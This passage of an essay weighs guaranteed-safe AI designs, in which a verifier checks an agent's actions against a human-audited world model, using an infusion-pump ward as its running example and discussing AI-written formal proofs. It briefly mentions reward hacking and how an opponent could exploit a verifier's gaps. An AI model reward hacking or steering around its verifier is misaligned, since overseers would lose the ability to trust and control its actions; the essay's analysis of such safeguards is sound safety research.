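The method may be most useful for checking the probabilities in an explicit world model. A language model could draft an ontology of pumps and blockages, people could correct it, and engineers could use its terms to write goals for the agent. The agent's choices would then show whether it relies on the same probabilities as the written model. If the estimate for one transition kept changing with something the ontology leaves out, such as the brand of tubing, the ontology might lack a distinction that the agent makes, but people would discover this only if they thought to vary the brand.

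Richens and colleagues are more ambitious. They point out that agents may become capable in environments that people can't yet model, which is a major obstacle for proposals such as guaranteed-safe AI. Their theorem guarantees that a sufficiently capable agent's policy contains a model of its environment, and that this model gets more accurate as the agent gets better at long tasks. They expect safety problems such as reward hacking (scoring well without doing what the designers intended) to matter most when agents are good at long tasks. They want researchers to develop extraction methods that work at larger scale. In *General agents need world models*, a summary for general readers, they suggest using the extracted model to debug an agent's behaviour even in environments that people don't fully understand.

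The theorem strengthens the argument by Dalrymple and colleagues that a dangerously capable system must itself be able to predict the world well. But it shows only that the agent's policy contains the information needed for those predictions, not that the agent uses it to plan. The extracted model is also just a table of probabilities, with 2,000 entries even in the small test environment. People could read each entry only because the investigator had already named the states. In an environment that nobody understands, finding the right states to name would be the harder part.

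## Judging whether an agent held to the audited model can compete

A hospital ward could use either of two controllers for its infusion pumps. The first may act only when a verifier has proved the action acceptable within a model of the ward that people have audited. The second uses a model that it learned from years of hospital recordings and that nobody can read. According to an old argument, the second controller must perform better. People write slowly, so any model they write will be small. They also know a great deal that they can't put into words. Someone has to connect the words to sensor readings, and some things, especially other people, don't follow short rules. The most useful concepts may be ones nobody has thought of yet, and the world changes before reviewers finish checking the model. A system that learns directly from data avoids most of these limits, so it should predict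 better and find better plans.

If V is how well a plan would turn out on the real ward, the restriction costs the first controller

cost = (highest V among all plans) − (highest V among plans that pass the proof).

This can't be negative, because the second controller may use any plan that the first may use. It can be zero if one of the best plans passes. A controller also has to find a good plan to benefit from it. Gemini played Connect Four much better when it planned in a readable program than when it chose moves directly, so a written model can help an agent as well as restrict it.

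### What has become cheap

Cheap drafting undermines much of the first premise. Cyc's axioms cost nearly $6 each, while the triples in GPTKB 2.0 cost less than 0.02 cents each, although a triple takes far less thought to write than an axiom.

It also weakens the historical argument that programs built from readable rules lost to neural networks and would lose again. In *Research Agenda* (2025), Ruthenis, who wants to compress a huge dataset into a short readable program, accepts that learning by adjusting symbolic structures works badly because the right structure is hard to find. He wants only the final model to be symbolic. A language model that drafts an ontology already works roughly this way. It learned about pumps, for example, through neural network training, and then writes what it learned in symbolic form.

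Proofs also take less expert work than they used to. For years the standard example of how much work they took was seL4, a small operating-system kernel. According to Kleppmann's *Prediction* (2025), verifying its 8,700 lines of code took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof, or more than four hours of expert work per line of code. In October 2026 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, and Theorem, a formal-methods company, published proofs about 123 open-source software libraries. According to Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), such work used to take years of expert effort.

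EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes the method. The libraries already had fuzz tests, which feed a program large numbers of generated inputs to see whether it crashes. The researchers restated what each test tested for as a property of the compiled program, and Claude wrote a proof that the property holds for every input under 64 megabytes. The core of the Rocq proof checker then checked the proof. The project took a few weeks. It produced 180 million lines of proof according to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026), and a billion according to Keles's *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (2026).

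The comparison with seL4 makes the new work look somewhat better than it is. The seL4 proof shows that the kernel does what its specification requires, whereas Claude's proofs show that a program won't crash, misuse memory or fail one of its built-in checks. A library could pass and still return wrong answers. Claude also failed to prove some of the targets. But a team at Google DeepMind has proved something closer to the seL4 result for the messaging app Signal's encryption code. Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol* reports that AI agents wrote 5.3 million lines of proof about the compiled code and flagged 1 percent of the codebase for people to review.

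### Why software is an easy case

A proof checker rejects any invalid proof that a language model writes, as Kleppmann points out, but no program can reject every false rule the model writes about syringe pumps.

Software has other advantages. The compiled program is a complete description of what has to be verified, and chip designers have documented what each instruction does. When a bug blocked a proof, Claude could change the code, whereas someone modelling patients can't change the patients to suit the model.

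Even here, the proofs depend on a model. Claude's proofs cover single-threaded programs with a fixed amount of memory, running on one family of processors under a modelled version of Linux. Ammann expects a shift towards specifications and assumptions. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), who write for a verification firm, say in *The proof is in the spec* that they already see it. Metz writes in *Cyber Defence* that designers can't anticipate everything that will go wrong once people use an application.

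The text that people read can also differ from what the machine checked. In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier-Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, as a paper with a machine-checked proof. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the proof in the paper doesn't correspond to the machine-checked one. Hansen thinks the checked version does solve the problem, and OpenAI thinks its models may have found two different proofs. Mathematicians lose little but time from such a mismatch. But if an auditor approved the English description of a pump model while the verifier used a different formal one, the auditor would not have checked the model that the verifier used.

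### Knowledge that nobody can write down

The *Singapore Consensus* (Tegmark, Mindermann and colleagues, 2025), a statement of research priorities from a conference of more than 100 people, discusses extracting part of what a neural network has learned as formally verified code. It compares the network to a physicist who has discovered how to steer a rocket and can usually write the method as a program, but can't write down how he recognises his mother. It counts the approach as a form of capability reduction, because the code contains only what the system can write and verify. Even people who favour the approach therefore expect it to lose some capability.

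Faster drafting doesn't help with knowledge that can't be written in a form people can audit. Someone could print the billions of numbers in an image-recognition network as a program, but nobody could audit it. Much of what nurses know is probably also impossible to write in an auditable form. An experienced nurse may notice that a patient's breathing looks wrong before any monitor sounds an alarm, and be unable to say what she saw.

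The best reply is that a safety proof may not need this knowledge. A neural network could watch the patient's breathing and suggest a lower dose, and the verifier would only have to show that the suggested dose stays within the written limits. This works only if the unwritten knowledge isn't needed to tell safe actions from dangerous ones, just to choose among safe ones. Suppose that 5 milligrams an hour is safe for nearly everyone but not for the patient whose breathing looks wrong. The designers must then either set a lower limit for every patient or rely on an unaudited network.

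The agent's ability also depends on how strictly developers hold it to the model. They could train it only on simulations from the audited model, so that it knew nothing about hospitals except what people had approved. That would make it much easier to say what the agent knows, but the agent would never learn to notice the breathing. If developers instead trained it on everything and had a verifier check its actions, it would keep more of the learner's ability.

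### Connecting words to sensor readings

A proof about "Pump 12, serves, Patient A" can apply to a real ward only if some system can determine from the controller's camera images and electrical signals when that pump is attached to that patient. For most everyday concepts, only a neural network does this well.

Dalrymple and colleagues rank safety specifications on eight levels, from 0 for no specification to 7 for one that captures everything people want. This arrangement is at level 4, because people write the top of the specification in logic, but networks that nobody has interpreted tie its terms to physical states. Level 5 is the first at which people have audited every part.

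Suppose the network judges 30 pumps once a minute and is right 99.99 percent of the time. It makes 43,200 judgements a day and gets about four wrong. Most errors that last a minute would do no harm. The dangerous errors are the ones that repeat. For instance, staff might push two beds together in an arrangement missing from the network's training data, causing it to misread the same line all night.

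The need to connect symbols to the world, which researchers call grounding, need not make the audited controller perform worse than its learned rival. The rival also depends on cameras and can misread the same beds, and the audited controller can use the same network. But because that network can make mistakes, a proof about the audited model is not a proof about patients.

Engineers can sometimes change a ward's equipment to replace a judgement about images with a signal that people can test and reason about. For example, a connector with a chip in it could report which patient's line is attached. It is much harder to imagine a connector that could report whether someone is "in distress" or "harmed".

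### Allowing for what people might do

Dalrymple and colleagues point out that a readable and highly accurate model of human behaviour would amount to artificial general intelligence. They would therefore settle for a set of things a nurse might do, and the proof must cover all of them.

Whether this is useful depends on the size of the set. In an example with invented figures, a patient must never receive more than 10 milligrams of a painkiller in any hour and needs at least 3 from the pump to be comfortable. A nurse can also give extra doses of 2 milligrams by hand.

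| Extra doses the model allows in an hour | Highest pump rate that passes the proof |
|---|---|
| None | 10 mg an hour |
| Up to 1 | 8 mg an hour |
| Up to 3 | 4 mg an hour |
| Up to 4 | 2 mg an hour |
| Up to 5 | 0 |
| Any number | No rate passes |

If the nurse may give four extra doses, every pump rate that passes leaves the patient in pain. If she may give any number, even switching the pump off fails, because her extra doses alone could exceed the limit. Seeing each extra dose as she gives it wouldn't help the controller, since she might give them all in the last minute of the hour.

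A competing agent with a learned model would run the pump at up to 8 milligrams, because it would have learned that nurses hardly ever give more than one extra dose. On almost every day, its patients would be more comfortable than those of the agent held to the audited model. But on the rare day when a nurse gave three extra doses, a patient could receive 14 milligrams.

There are several ways to narrow the set, each with a drawback. The hospital could fit the drug cabinet with a lock that releases only one extra dose an hour, so that the model's assumption is true whatever the nurse intends. Dalrymple and colleagues note that engineers have written adequate models by hand where the environment is known or controllable, as for aircraft controllers, and the lock would make the ward more controllable. But it would also stop a nurse who had a good reason to take a second extra dose within the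 hour.

The specification could instead cover only what the pump delivers. That is easy to prove, and it leaves the patient unprotected against the combination.

The model could instead include a probability, such as a second extra dose in one hour out of 1,000. But people change their habits in response to machines. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of drivers who become more aggressive around self-driving cars once they are used to them. Similarly, nurses might give extra doses more freely once they trusted the controller to compensate, which would make the old estimate wrong.

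A single system can mix these methods, using a strict model of its sensors and a loose model of the people around it. This seems the right approach for a hospital, where a few locks and rules can prevent most of what a person might otherwise do. It is much less promising when the people are traders or hackers, who have no reason to limit themselves to the actions a model allows for.

### Concepts that no person has

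An audited model can contain only ideas that its auditors understand. In *Research Agenda*, Ruthenis accepts that the most compact description of the world may use a language as alien to people as the inside of a neural network, but he expects a chain of simple definitions to be the shortest way to introduce such a language. If those definitions exist, the shortest program will use them, because ten thousand lines of ordinary definitions would add less than one megabyte to the program, while a network with a billion two-byte weights would add 2 gigabytes.

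The weak point of this argument is its condition that the definitions exist. If a concept has no short definition, the shortest program would contain the network itself, and the readable model would include a black box. Recognising a face may be an example.

Ruthenis thinks such cases are unimportant because people can already read most of their own world models, in steps small enough for working memory. One reader objected that this is false in most fields, since native speakers can't state the grammar they use and good researchers can't explain their taste in problems. Ruthenis answered that people do have to reverse-engineer their intuitions, but the part they can read includes every result of science and technology. The reader replied that science looks readable because scientists have to explain their steps to each other, but the steps inside one scientist's head often aren't readable.

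The same reader guessed, with "huge uncertainty", that if people understood a world model from a future GPT-10 as well as they understand their own, it would be about as useful as GPT-6. An agent four generations behind would lose any open competition. The gap might matter less for Ruthenis's purpose, which is to obtain a few particular pieces of knowledge, such as how to interpret neural networks fully.

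Other commenters doubted that anyone could build the model at all:

- One argued that the plan needs a revolution in program induction, the automatic discovery of programs that reproduce given data. Ruthenis replied that people who wanted to travel at 120 kilometres an hour didn't get there by breeding better horses, and that he would use different theory, not better versions of existing tools. The commenter answered that researchers in program induction have used neural methods and layered representations for years, and asked which practical algorithms the new theory had produced. Ruthenis moved the discussion to private messages.
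- Another cited a 2006 theorem by Shane Legg, which shows that a computable predictor has to be more complex if it is to predict more complex sequences. Ruthenis replied that complex doesn't mean tangled. Wikipedia is far too big for anyone's memory, but people use it easily because they look up one article at a time.
- Steven Byrnes, who proposed the labelled map of a black box, objected that a good world model needs an agent to build it. There is no end to what one could learn about wrinkled shirts, and only something with wants can decide what is worth learning. Ruthenis would choose the training data to suit the question, and let the human operator supply the wants.

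The reply about Wikipedia is the strongest of these, but it fits looking things up better than auditing. A proof may depend on hundreds of entries together, and someone reading them one at a time would miss problems like the two morphine pumps. On program induction, the critic has the stronger case so far, because Ruthenis has given reasons to hope but no working method. None of this applies to models that use only familiar concepts, which are enough to model pumps.

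### Keeping the model current

A learner can absorb a new fact as soon as it has the data, but an audited model can't be updated until its auditors have reviewed the change. The reviewing may be affordable. If a hospital's model has 10,000 rules, 1 percent of them change each month, and a reviewer needs 20 minutes for each change, the reviewing takes about 33 hours a month. At the same rates, a model with 10 million rules would need about 200 full-time reviewers, which a government could pay for. But the reviewers might not read carefully. At the software company where AI doubled developers' output, people reviewed a smaller share of that output.

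Delay is harder to make up for. If a manufacturer changes how a pump's alarm works on Monday and the reviewers approve the new rule on Friday, the controller uses a false model for four days. If the monitors that Ammann wants detected the mismatch, the controller could hand the affected pumps back to the nurses until Friday. On a ward, that keeps patients safe with modest disruption. If the controller were defending a computer network instead, an attacker could use those four days.

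### Which domains this favours

An audited model already suffices where people made the rules or can enforce them, as in board games, aircraft control and, more recently, keeping software from crashing. In such fields, a learned rival that nobody can vouch for may also be barred, however good its average results, because regulators certify aircraft, nuclear plants and medical devices before anyone may use them. Dalrymple and colleagues compare this with bridges. About a quarter of those built in the 1870s collapsed within ten years, and better theory has since brought the rate below 0.4 percent a decade.

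For a pump controller on a working ward, the more realistic use of the audited model is as a check on a stronger learner. The learner proposes an action, and the verifier tries to prove it acceptable. If the proof fails, the controller falls back on a simple action known to be safe, such as holding the current rate and calling a nurse. If 95 percent of proposals pass and the simple action is worth 60 percent as much as the learner's, the combination keeps 98 percent of the learner's value (0.95 + 0.05 × 0.6). This calculation assumes that nobody is choosing which proposals fail. An opponent who knew the verifier's limits would try to keep the agent in situations where the proof fails. Electricity grids may suit the same arrangement, because physics describes most of what happens in them and operators can limit the rest. ARIA's move to software means there will be less evidence about this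 than there might have been.

Nobody has shown that an audited model would be enough, or even a useful check, for an agent that runs a company, manages an economy or negotiates with people whose goals differ from its own. Scientific research may be the hardest case, because a research agent is supposed to find things that the audited model leaves out. A verifier could still prove narrower statements about the agent, such as which computers it can reach and which chemicals it can order. Those proofs would need only a small model, but they would not show whether the agent's discoveries were safe to use.
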